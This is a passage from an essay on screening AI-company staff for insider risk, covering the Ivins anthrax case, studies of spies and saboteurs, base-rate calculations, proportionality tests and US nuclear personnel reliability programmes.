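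Officials missed several warning signs about Ivins. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. She had seen a dangerous side of him about a year before the Army hired him, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. On clearance forms he put question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him what they meant. Schouten said that officials didn't read letters from his therapists because of their "length and illegibility".

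Officials therefore had several clues in different places, and apparently nobody was assigned to put them together. According to Culp, Ivins repeatedly gave the Army permission to obtain his treatment records, but it never examined them. His manner also helped him. He wrote witty poems for retiring colleagues, and the panel thought he had cultivated an air of "benign eccentricity" that hid his obsessions. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about this "halo effect", in which people assume that a colleague they like is trustworthy.

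The panel urged organisations to keep the right to read employees' psychiatric records, to use it even when an employee shows no symptoms, and to deny scientists access to pathogens if they refuse to renew their consent. Culp agrees and complains that federal rules for pathogen laboratories stayed much more lenient. The proposal might have worked with Ivins, but employees who know that a security officer will read their therapist's notes have a strong reason to say less in therapy or avoid it, which would make the notes less revealing. An AI company would also struggle to defend such a demand under US disability law, which limits what medical questions employers can ask staff. It could more easily apply the simpler lesson of making one person responsible for following up every odd or incomplete answer on a disclosure form.

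### Doubts about the evidence, and the problem of hindsight

The case against Ivins depended heavily on genetic evidence linking the letters to RMR-1029, a flask of spores he had created and maintained. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this evidence at the FBI's request. It found the genetic results consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but judged the link weaker than the Department of Justice had stated. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored this possibility. The council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

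These doubts matter because the panel used Ivins's private history to support the conclusion that he sent the letters, but also interpreted that history in light of the letters, which are why it looks so ominous. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* quotes the panel's argument that a man who had burgled buildings without being caught would have had little difficulty posting letters unseen at night. That is true, but almost anyone could have posted letters unseen at night, whether or not they had a history of burglary.

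Annette Hanson, a forensic psychiatrist, made a similar criticism in The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*. She objected that the panel had declared guilty a man who never stood trial, and that it had not acknowledged how far its conclusion rested on psychological interpretation. She added that any profile of bioterrorists would be especially unreliable because there have been so few of them. The panel's members denied that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). They still judged that Ivins's psychology and past behaviour had disposed him to the crime, which is open to much of the same criticism. Hanson also thought the links between the panel's organisers and the FBI gave an appearance of bias, and CBS News notes that the panel's chairman had consulted for the FBI during the investigation.

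Small signs also look more significant in hindsight. Emptywheel's blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011) accepts that the question marks on a form from 1987 should have prompted questions at the time, but calls it odd that experts singled them out more than twenty years later. An investigator in 1987 would have seen one ambiguous answer among thousands of forms, many of them probably just as untidy.

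Steven Hatfill, an earlier suspect in the investigation, shows how misleading such signs can be. He had worked at the same laboratory, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic used against it. Many people told the FBI they suspected him. If he had died in 2003, a panel reading his file might have found plenty of "missed signs". But the antibiotic was also consistent with treatment for a persistent infection he had, and investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

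Barring Ivins from working with anthrax would have been reasonable even if he had nothing to do with the letters, because repeated burglary is a strong ground for keeping someone away from a dangerous pathogen. An exclusion should be judged by what officials knew or could properly have found out at the time. By that standard, the Army failed by ignoring the leads it had.

### Moral condemnation and security relevance

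Two more invented employees, Tom and Lena, both want to evaluate a model with its safeguards turned off. Tom sexually assaulted an acquaintance after a party six years ago. He pleaded guilty, completed his probation and disclosed the conviction when he applied. He has handled confidential material for twelve years without a lapse. Lena is one of the most popular people in the company. She also looks after the ropes at a climbing club, where for two years she has signed safety records for inspections she never carried out, though nobody has been hurt.

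Lena may be a greater risk as an evaluator than Tom, even though what he did is far worse and many colleagues would refuse to work with him. She has repeatedly certified safety checks that she didn't do, and certifying safety checks is largely what the job involves. The company should find out why she did it, compare her test reports with the logs, and have someone repeat a sample of her tests. If it ignores what she did with the ropes because she is likeable, it makes the same mistake as the people who were charmed by Ivins.

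Tom's clean record is evidence in his favour because it comes from the setting that matters, but it does not prove that he can be trusted. Bunn and Sagan mention Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. A clean record may also mean that nobody looked for lapses. The company still has to protect anyone who would share a closed room with Tom, which might justify keeping him out of paired work there.

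Some people would bar Tom whatever his record with secrets. They argue that the public has to trust those who guard dangerous models because it can't inspect their work, and that it could reasonably refuse to trust a man who has done something so grave. Many professions demand good character as well as competence. US law has a comparable rule for access to the most closely held secrets. ODNI's directive bars anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, regardless of how the crime relates to the job. An agency can waive the bar if it would otherwise have approved the person, so even under this rule a grave crime doesn't always disqualify someone.

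Grave wrongdoing justifies discipline, but not a security finding. A court can punish Tom, and his employer can dismiss him after a fair process. A security finding is a claim about what he is likely to do with his access. If the company doesn't believe that claim, it should not put it in his file, where later employers may read it as a warning that he leaks secrets. A team that uses security findings to express disgust will also get worse at its job, because it will focus on people it finds repellent and overlook people like Lena.

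The reply is stronger as an account of what a security team should decide, and a company could accept it without giving Tom the role. A company that believes nobody convicted of a serious violent or sexual crime should hold certain positions can publish that as a condition of eligibility, with the offences listed and a time limit, and defend it openly as a judgement about public trust. In California and New York, it would still have to comply with the laws on conviction records.

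## How well private conduct predicts harm by insiders

A company that keeps Lena away from testing because of her false safety records is predicting how she would behave as an evaluator, and it can defend that prediction with the details of her case. Screening thousands of people for debts, arrests or affairs relies on the more general claim that people with such histories cause harm more often than others. Researchers have closely studied several hundred insiders who caused harm but have rarely compared them with colleagues who didn't.

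### What studies of offenders found

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Coders at a Defense Department research centre took the facts mainly from newspapers, biographies and other public sources. Herbig reports simple percentages because 209 people are too few for more complex statistics.

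A third of the 209 spies reportedly had debt problems in the six months before they began spying. Seventeen per cent seemed greedy or eager for money, 10 per cent had marital problems and 10 per cent had begun an affair. While they were spying, 21 per cent showed wealth they couldn't explain. The true shares may be higher, because public sources often omit such details.

Money seems to motivate spies less than it used to. It was a motive for 45 per cent of those who started spying in the 1980s but for 28 per cent of the 67 who started in 1990 or later, and 68 per cent of the later group received no payment. A check for debt alone would probably miss a larger share of the recent spies than of the earlier ones.

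The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, used case files and interviews with people who knew the cases to study insiders who had attacked or misused their employers' computer systems between 1996 and 2002. Their 2005 report on sabotage covers 49 incidents, and 30 per cent of the saboteurs had an arrest record. Their 2004 report covers 26 insiders at banks and other financial firms, most of them fraudsters, and roughly a quarter had an arrest record. Two further volumes of *Insider Threat Study* (2008) cover technology and telecommunications companies (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore) and government agencies (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues).

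The fraudsters mostly wanted money, but in attacks on critical infrastructure the most common motive was revenge after something had gone wrong at work, according to Security Magazine. Such a grievance would not appear in a credit report or a court record.

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) examined more than 120 British insider cases in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). About three-quarters of the insiders acted on their own initiative, and only 6 per cent joined the organisation to abuse their access. In a paper on computer misuse, CPNI sorted its cases into types that included fraud, sabotage, leaks and help for outside hackers. No single fact about someone's private life is likely to predict all of these.

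In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) also state that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining. A background check at hiring would miss many of the problems that drove them, because the debt or grievance did not exist yet.

### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) combines findings of this kind into a model of how an employee comes to do harm. The person starts with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. Stress then builds up, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a bad performance review. The person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the employer either ignores this or handles it badly. The risk grows as these factors accumulate.

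Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite research on attacks on computer systems in which 80 per cent of the offenders had already come to their employers' attention, for reasons such as lateness, arguments with colleagues and security violations. Most of these reasons involve conduct at work.

The model also implies that excluding someone clumsily can increase the danger. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. A company that withdraws someone's access over a private matter should therefore do it calmly and check that the person has no other way in.

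Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever harm their employers. But they also claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Their evidence can't support this, because almost anyone's life would look troubled after investigators had spent months going through it.

According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, practitioners and researchers have spent 20 years developing and reviewing the model. That work may have made it clearer and more useful in conversation. But to test how well it predicts harm, researchers would have to score a large group of employees and then track who causes harm.

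### The missing comparison

Nearly all these studies start with people who did harm. They can show how common debt is among spies, but to estimate how likely a person in debt is to spy, a researcher also needs to know how many loyal colleagues are in debt.

Thirty per cent of the saboteurs had arrest records, but they do not seem to have had them much more often than other Americans. Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012, from a national survey, that police had arrested between 25 and 41 per cent of young Americans by the age of 23, leaving out minor traffic offences. The comparison is rough, because the saboteurs were mostly men, many were older, and some employers turn away applicants with records. But if the rates are similar, an employer learns almost nothing about the risk of sabotage from an arrest alone.

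Debt could be a better sign, but Herbig's figures can't establish this because they don't show how common debt trouble is among loyal staff with clearances. About a third of the spies had trouble with debt. That would be three times the rate among loyal staff if 11 per cent of them had the same trouble, but debt would not help predict who will spy if the rate among loyal staff were also a third.

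Hindsight affected how people read Bruce Ivins's file, and it affects these studies too. Reporters and prosecutors examine a convicted spy's marriage and bank accounts, but a loyal engineer's affair usually stays unknown, so private trouble looks more typical of spies than it is.

Vetting distorts the figures in the opposite direction, as it may have done in Sarbin's count of gay spies. Agencies refuse clearances to many people with large gambling debts, so a study of spies would find few heavy gamblers even if heavy gamblers were much more likely to spy. Insiders with orderly private lives may also be the hardest to catch, so studies would miss them.

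Research on other kinds of misconduct has included proper comparison groups. In 2019, John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used leaked data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, to compare professionals who had used the site with those who hadn't. Police officers and financial advisers who used it were significantly more likely to have committed misconduct at work. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer used it were more than twice as likely to have committed misconduct.

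This is evidence that private and professional dishonesty tend to go together, and it counts against the view that private life never matters. But misconduct by police officers and financial advisers is fairly common, whereas very few people sell state secrets or model weights, so even doubling the risk that someone will do so leaves it very small.

Martin, a former head of CPNI, and Mercer call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" and report that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors, but they cite evidence linking traits such as narcissism and psychopathy to a slightly higher risk. PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes insider threat as a problem with "no ground truth, innumerable variables, and sparse data".

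### Why most flagged employees would be harmless

Even a conduct check that worked fairly well would mostly pick out harmless people, because dangerous insiders are so rare. Suppose 2,000 employees have sensitive access and two of them would cause serious harm. The company flags certain private conduct. The flag catches 60 per cent of the people who would cause harm and wrongly picks out 10 per cent of everyone else. These are invented figures, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

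- Dangerous employees flagged: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average
- Harmless employees flagged: 0.1 × 1,998 ≈ 200
- Total flagged: about 201
- Chance that a flagged employee is dangerous: 1.2 ÷ 201 ≈ 0.6 per cent

The flag raises an employee's chance of being dangerous from 0.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. This roughly sixfold increase comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the 60 per cent divided by the 10 per cent. But about 200 of the 201 flagged employees are false positives, people who would never have caused harm. The company would also miss, on average, 0.8 of the two dangerous employees.

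The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the example | People flagged | Dangerous people among them | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Harm is ten times rarer (2 dangerous people among 20,000) | 2,001 | 1.2 | 0.06% |
| The flag catches every dangerous person | 202 | 2 | 1% |
| The flag wrongly picks out 1% instead of 10% | 21 | 1.2 | 5.7% |
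| The flag wrongly picks out 0.1% | 3.2 | 1.2 | 38% |

Catching every dangerous employee would barely raise the share of flagged employees who are dangerous, because nearly all the flags would still fall on harmless people. Reducing the number of wrong flags helps much more. For a flagged employee to have an even chance of being dangerous, the company could wrongly flag only about one in 1,700 harmless employees. Debt, divorce and heavy drinking are each far too common among harmless employees to meet that limit.

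A company could instead require two warning signs. If two flags were each as accurate as the original and independent of each other, requiring both would catch 36 per cent of dangerous employees and wrongly pick out 1 per cent of the rest. About 3.5 per cent of the people with both flags would be dangerous. The gain would be smaller in practice because private troubles cluster. Divorce often leads to debt, and some people drink more during both, whether or not they would ever betray an employer. This clustering also limits what a security team can conclude from finding several items from Shaw and Sellers's model in one person's life.

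Two dangerous people in 2,000 may be too high an estimate. ClearanceJobs (2017) put the number of Americans with clearances at more than 3 million. The 67 recent spies in Herbig's data began spying over a span of 26 years, which is two or three a year, and some had no clearance. Others must have gone uncaught, but even if the true number were ten times as high, fewer than one cleared person in 100,000 would start spying in a given year.

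Insider harm could be more common among people who guard model weights, because they are few and a foreign state might put great effort into recruiting one of them. Nobody has enough cases to estimate the rate, so any figure a company gives for how likely a guard flagged for private conduct is to steal weights is a guess.

### The polygraph table

The National Research Council made a similar calculation for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined polygraph tests on 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test was quite accurate, which was optimistic for routine screening.

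| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To protect loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

When the test is set to catch most spies, about 0.5 per cent of the people who fail are spies, which is close to the result for the invented conduct flag. When it is set to fail fewer people, about 5 per cent of those who fail are spies, but eight of the ten spies keep their access and can cite a passed test. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

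When a company screens staff for private conduct, moving the threshold for review only trades one kind of mistake for another. If it reviews everyone who owes more than $10,000, for example, it will question many harmless people about their car loans, but raising the threshold to $200,000 will miss people willing to steal over smaller debts. Better judgement by the reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake somewhat.

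### Software that looks for insiders

Researchers have recently tested whether AI models can detect insider threats from logs of computer activity. These tests concern conduct at work, but here too most flags are false because threats are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 examined 385 logs, four of which contained an insider threat. The model found all four but also flagged 39 of the 381 ordinary logs, or about 10 per cent. Only about one flag in eleven was correct, even though threats made up 1 per cent of the set, which is probably a much larger share than in an ordinary office. When the set contained no threats, the model flagged 45 logs.

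Some ways of scoring these systems hide the problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) compares models on synthetic company records. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on a standard measure of verdict quality, but DeepSeek had a baseline false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent and Llama one of 81.3 per cent. DeepSeek escalated three people for review and Llama escalated 41. A company that looked only at the verdict score could buy a system that treats nearly everyone as a suspect.

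Much of this research also depends on artificial data. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses a CERT dataset of simulated office activity and scripted insider incidents. One release contains 70 scripted insiders across three scenarios. A model may recognise these scripts but still fail with a real employee whose behaviour they don't cover. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than those tested, but real insiders will be just as rare.

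### Why biosecurity advisers rejected a national programme

After the FBI identified Ivins as the anthrax mailer, the US government considered requiring everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens to join a national personnel reliability programme. The armed forces already ran such programmes for people who handled nuclear weapons. These programmes combine background investigations with medical and psychological checks, and supervisors keep watching for signs of trouble.

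In its 2009 report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national personnel reliability programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It found little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous insiders, whom it considered extremely rare and very hard to predict. It also feared that intrusive checks would drive scientists away from research on vaccines and treatments. Federal rules already required the FBI to check people before they could work with these pathogens, and the board preferred to strengthen existing measures and encourage staff to report concerns about colleagues.

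The board did consider private life relevant. Its list of desirable traits included having no felony convictions, no ties to terrorists and no vulnerability to coercion, as well as emotional stability and a clean professional record. But it doubted whether a formal national programme would find enough additional dangerous people to justify the burden. Scientists had considerable influence on the board and would have borne much of that burden, which may have affected its advice. However, supporters of a national programme had no good evidence that it would work either.

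Some of this reasoning applies to AI companies. A long inquiry into every researcher's private life would push some of them to competitors, and few of those who stayed would turn out to be dangerous. The NSABB's confidence in existing checks applies less well, because no federal rule requires the FBI to check people who handle model weights. Many thousands of scientists had approval to work with dangerous pathogens, whereas an AI company may have only a few dozen people who handle its weights. It can examine them individually, so it doesn't have to rely on a crude warning sign.

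### What gave the warning in two AI cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the prosecution, he began copying confidential information about Google's AI chips and data centres in May 2022. He pasted it into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While still at Google, he took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work.

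Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator he had wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then suspended his access, searched his network records and found the earlier uploads.

The upload at work was one warning sign, but Google cut off his access only after learning of another, a business he ran outside work. That business was much more closely linked to his role than a debt or an affair would have been, because it depended on the same expertise and he stood to profit from what he was copying. Nothing in the public charges suggests that checking his finances or relationships when Google hired him, about three years before he started copying files, would have revealed a problem.

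Ding fits a known pattern. InformationWeek's *The Mind of the Inside Attacker* reports that three-quarters of known thieves of intellectual property had authorised access to what they stole, and that about 65 per cent had a new job lined up. But most people who change jobs steal nothing. If a tenth of an AI company's 2,000 staff leave in a year, a flag on departures would pick out 200 people, about as many as the hypothetical conduct flag. Unlike the conduct flag, the departure flag lets a company respond with little effort and without insulting anyone, by reviewing the recent downloads of everyone who resigns.

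The OpenAI case is still an accusation. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who was then an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. According to a court filing cited by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

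If the allegations are true, the clearest warnings were the recorder and the searches, both of which involved the workplace or the employer's systems. The contact with the royal took place outside work, though a rule requiring staff to report approaches from people close to foreign governments might have revealed it earlier if he had obeyed it. An offer like the royal's is weak evidence by itself, since many governments and investors want to hire AI engineers and most of the engineers they approach do nothing wrong. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers drew a lesson about access rather than private life, which was that AI companies need tighter controls on which sensitive information employees can reach.

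Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since neither man is known to have taken model weights. How companies discover insiders also affects which cases become public. AI companies record a great deal about what staff do on their systems but know much less about their debts or marriages, so they will mostly catch people who did something noticeable at work. An employee with heavy debts who copied files more carefully than Ding may not have been caught.

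## How far the size of the possible harm lowers the bar

Private conduct predicts insider harm poorly, but a company might act on it anyway because the possible harm is immense. If a stolen model could help someone start an epidemic, the company may not want an employee with a warning sign in her file to handle the weights, even if she is almost certainly harmless. According to this argument from catastrophe, even a small probability of such harm is reason enough to bar her, because barring one person does little harm by comparison.

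### The break-even calculation

Excluding a person is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the person would otherwise cause harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the loss from excluding them. The harm therefore has to be more than 1/p times the loss.

In the invented company of 2,000 employees, the conduct flag applied to 201 people, of whom 1.2 on average were dangerous, so the probability p that a flagged person was dangerous was about 0.6 per cent. If exclusion would always prevent the harm, excluding a flagged person is worthwhile when the harm a dangerous person would cause is more than about 168 times the loss from excluding one person.

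Suppose each exclusion costs $500,000, counting lost work, recruitment and the damage to the employee's career. For exclusion to be worth that cost, the possible harm has to exceed about $84 million, and the theft of a leading model could plausibly do more damage than that. But the threshold rises quickly if exclusion reduces the risk by less.

| Assumption | Risk that exclusion removes | Harm must be at least | At $500,000 per exclusion |
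|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion always prevents the harm | 0.6% | 168 times the cost | $84 million |
| Exclusion prevents it half the time | 0.3% | 335 times | $168 million |
| Two-person control already removes 90% of the risk | 0.06% | 1,675 times | $838 million |
| Both of the last two | 0.03% | 3,350 times | $1.7 billion |

### How big, how cheap and how effective

The 0.6 per cent is the chance that a flagged employee would do serious harm, which may fall short of catastrophe. A thief who copies the weights still has to run the model, or sell it to someone who can, and whoever uses it has to succeed in causing a catastrophe. H should therefore be an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Nobody knows how often a theft would lead to disaster. If one in a hundred led to a $100 billion disaster and the others cost $200 million each, the average would be about $1.2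 billion, enough to justify exclusion in the first three rows of the table but not in the fourth. If only one in a thousand led to disaster, the average would fall to about $300 million, and exclusion would no longer be justified once two-person control was in place.

Exclusion can also do harm by ending a specialist's career, and about 167 of every 168 people excluded would have done nothing wrong.

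Exclusion also does not always work. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so an employee barred from one system may find another way in. They also think the most harmful insiders are potentially those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. If a state wants a company's model weights and the company bars a custodian who has debts, the state can approach another custodian.

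### Would the argument bar everyone?

On average, the flag misses 0.8 dangerous people among the 1,799 employees with nothing in their files, so each of these employees has about a one in 2,250 chance of being dangerous. Because the average harm is $1.2 billion, or 2,400 times the cost of an exclusion, the formula would justify barring them too, which would leave nobody to guard the weights.

Somebody has to do the work, so the company should compare the flagged employee with the person who would replace her, not with an unfilled position. A typical unflagged colleague has a 0.04 per cent chance of being dangerous, so replacing the flagged employee with one removes about 0.55 percentage points of risk instead of 0.6, and the threshold rises only from 168 to about 181 times the cost. But replacing one unflagged employee with another removes no risk, so the argument no longer justifies barring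 everyone.

The comparison also shows why a company must show how the conduct bears on the role. If people with a certain kind of debt are no more dangerous than their colleagues, replacing them with those colleagues removes no risk, however large the possible harm. When the possible harm is very large, a company can act on weaker evidence that someone is dangerous, but it still needs some evidence.

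The original version of the argument does hold for posts that the company can abolish, because nobody replaces the person removed. If twelve people can export weights and four would be enough, removing eight people's permissions reduces the risk regardless of their personal conduct.

### Lost expertise

The calculation so far counts only lost money and disappointment as the harms of exclusion, but losing an expert can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose two-person control is in place, and barring a flagged evaluator removes the remaining 0.06 per cent chance that she would cause a disaster. If her absence adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the company overlooks a dangerous ability and releases a model that causes an equally large disaster, barring her increases the overall danger. Assuming a disaster ten times worse would not justify barring her, because the expected harm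 would be ten times greater whether she was barred or not.

An excluded expert may also take her knowledge elsewhere. Just Security describes China as the main alternative destination for foreign AI researchers and notes that it recruits them through programmes such as Qiming. Stricter vetting can also cause shortages, even in an organisation as large as the US Air Force. Until 2016, its nuclear guards had to qualify under two reliability programmes. Air Force officials told Congress's auditor that too few people met both sets of standards, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*. Reviewers had found the overlap between the programmes redundant.

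Defenders of exclusion can reply that few people are irreplaceable and that a company can use someone's knowledge without giving her access. For example, an evaluator barred from a model with its safeguards turned off could still design tests for colleagues to run. Both points are often true, but a company should check that they apply to the person it wants to bar.

### Hidden problems

Excluding people who admit to a problem deters their colleagues from disclosing theirs, and it can also keep them away from a doctor.

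Some evidence comes from aviation. Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), and 56 per cent reported having avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their permission to fly. The true share may be lower because the pilots chose whether to answer, and the comparison is limited because a medical certificate is not a security check. But anyone whose work depends on appearing healthy has the same incentive to avoid care.

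A company can find some problems without the employee's help, such as debts that appear in court records. It is much less likely to learn about drinking, depression or a blackmail attempt unless someone tells it, so treating people harshly when they disclose does the most damage with problems like these.

### Other safeguards

Two-person control also covers dangerous people whom nobody suspects, which no conduct check can do. In the invented company, barring all 201 flagged employees would stop 1.2 of the two dangerous ones on average. A control that removed 90 per cent of the risk each employee poses would reduce the risk as much as stopping 1.8 of the two, without anyone losing access. Barring the 201 as well would raise that figure by only 0.12.

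The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, though, and a company would have to test its own controls to justify it. Dumas (2001), writing about nuclear forces, warns that giving responsibility to groups instead of individuals does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. He lists boredom, routine, isolation and long periods of stress among the causes of unreliability. A weights custodian who approves the same kind of transfer every day could experience most of them.

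Nuclear practice relies on several layers of protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) groups the two-man rule and personnel reliability programmes together as administrative procedures, alongside guards and engineered features of the weapons. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1991) considers both stable staff and effective safeguards on use essential. Vetting can strengthen the two-man rule, since the second person is only useful if they are trustworthy and awake. But vetting is a poor reason to bar someone whom a working control already keeps in check.

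### The proportionality test

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere have a method for judging whether a serious aim justifies a burden on a particular person. They ask four questions about the measure:

- **Legitimate aim:** does it pursue a purpose that can justify limiting someone's rights?
- **Suitability:** can it actually advance that purpose?
- **Necessity:** would something less restrictive work about as well?
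- **Balance:** is the benefit worth the burden on the person?

A great danger makes it easier to show that a measure has a legitimate aim, and it counts in the measure's favour when benefits are weighed against harms. It does not show that the measure is suitable or necessary.

The UK Supreme Court applied this test to a nuclear danger in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared that the bank's services would help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The court accepted that preventing this was important, but a majority struck the order down because other Iranian banks posed much the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat. A company would have a similar problem if it barred one indebted custodian but not three others who owed as much.

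US law does not generally require private employers to apply an equivalent test, but any company can use these questions as a checklist. Proportionality has a looser meaning in AI regulation, and companies should not confuse the two. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which examines seven American security regimes, uses the word to mean matching requirements to each organisation's level of risk and capacity. A company could satisfy that principle and still bar an employee when a milder step would have worked.

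### A ladder of measures

The necessity question only helps if the company has milder measures ready. The table lists seven, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Measure | What it involves | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The employee tells the security team about the problem | Secrecy was the main source of pressure |
| Support | The company offers debt advice, treatment or leave | Help can end the pressure or impairment |
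| Closer logging | Reviewers examine more of the person's activity | They could notice harm in time to stop it |
| Two-person control | A second person approves sensitive actions | The second person can recognise misuse and refuse |
| Reassignment | The employee moves to other duties | Only a few duties create the risk |
| Temporary exclusion | The employee loses access until a review date | The facts are unclear, or the problem should pass |
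| Permanent exclusion | The company plans no return | The risk is lasting and nothing milder controls it |

The order of severity can change from case to case. Two weeks without access may be a lighter burden than a permanent move to duller work. A mild measure can also be ineffective. Closer logging suits an evaluator if a colleague reads their prompts the same day, but it does little against the theft of weights if reviewers only look at the log after the files have gone.

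Dana, the invented employee with a hidden gambling debt, belongs on a different part of the ladder in each of her three possible roles. If she is a billing engineer, barring her from the models fails the suitability question, and it is enough to offer her support and require a second approver on refunds.

If she is an evaluator, excluding her would be suitable, but it would not be necessary if a second tester and a ban on phones controlled the risk about as well.

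If she is a weights custodian who can export files alone, temporarily excluding her from exports passes all four tests until the company requires an effective second approval or her finances recover. Permanent exclusion would fail the balance test if the debt were the only problem, because debts can end. But if she deliberately lied on the disclosure form, the company could reasonably move her to work that depends less on her word and keep her there after the debt is gone.

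### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy vets people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material through the *Human Reliability Program*, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations. These people need certification under the program as well as a "Q" clearance. Each year, the person's supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a security specialist review the case, and the person takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test. Managers can refuse certification over a concern the clearance process already resolved in the person's favour, and they must resolve any doubt against the person.

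Supervisors have to report thirteen types of concern, including arrests, deceit, threats, illegal drugs, alcohol use disorders, suicidal tendencies and "recurring financial irresponsibility". The list also covers moodiness, unusual stress and any unusual conduct that tends to show unreliability, which leaves much to the supervisor's judgment. Few of these concerns disqualify anyone automatically, but a firm rule bars people who have used a hallucinogen in the past five years or had a flashback from earlier use.

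In two ways, the programme ties its requirements to the job more closely than the clearance guidelines do. Doctors and psychologists may not assess anyone until the employer has given them a written analysis of that person's tasks. Before nominating a position for the programme, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable. This necessity test applies to positions rather than to the people who hold them.

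A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off these duties and keep them out of the areas that hold the material, even if they are escorted. A manager then has five business days to notify the person in writing. The regulation describes temporary removal as a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and removal is not in itself a reason to cut their pay.

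A manager can then reinstate the person, keep them away until they complete a specified step such as treatment, or begin revoking their certification, which the person can challenge at a hearing. Someone who returns after treatment for alcohol or drugs faces unannounced tests for three years. However, the rules on removal set no maximum length for the temporary stage.

### The military's Personnel Reliability Program

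The armed forces run a separate programme for people who handle, maintain or control nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) classes a position as "critical" if it combines access with technical knowledge and "controlled" if it gives access without that knowledge. Cooks and clerks without access are not in the programme, and commanders must keep the number of posts in it to the minimum the mission requires.

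A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, interviews each candidate and reviews their personnel file, and medical staff advise on the candidate's health. The official may also see police records and credit reports, and judges the whole person. The manual treats gambling debts much as SEAD 4 does, so Dana could keep or lose certification depending on what she did next.

Six conditions end certification automatically:

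- failing, or refusing to take part in, treatment for an alcohol use disorder
- trafficking in, producing or selling illegal drugs
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- loss of the security clearance
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person

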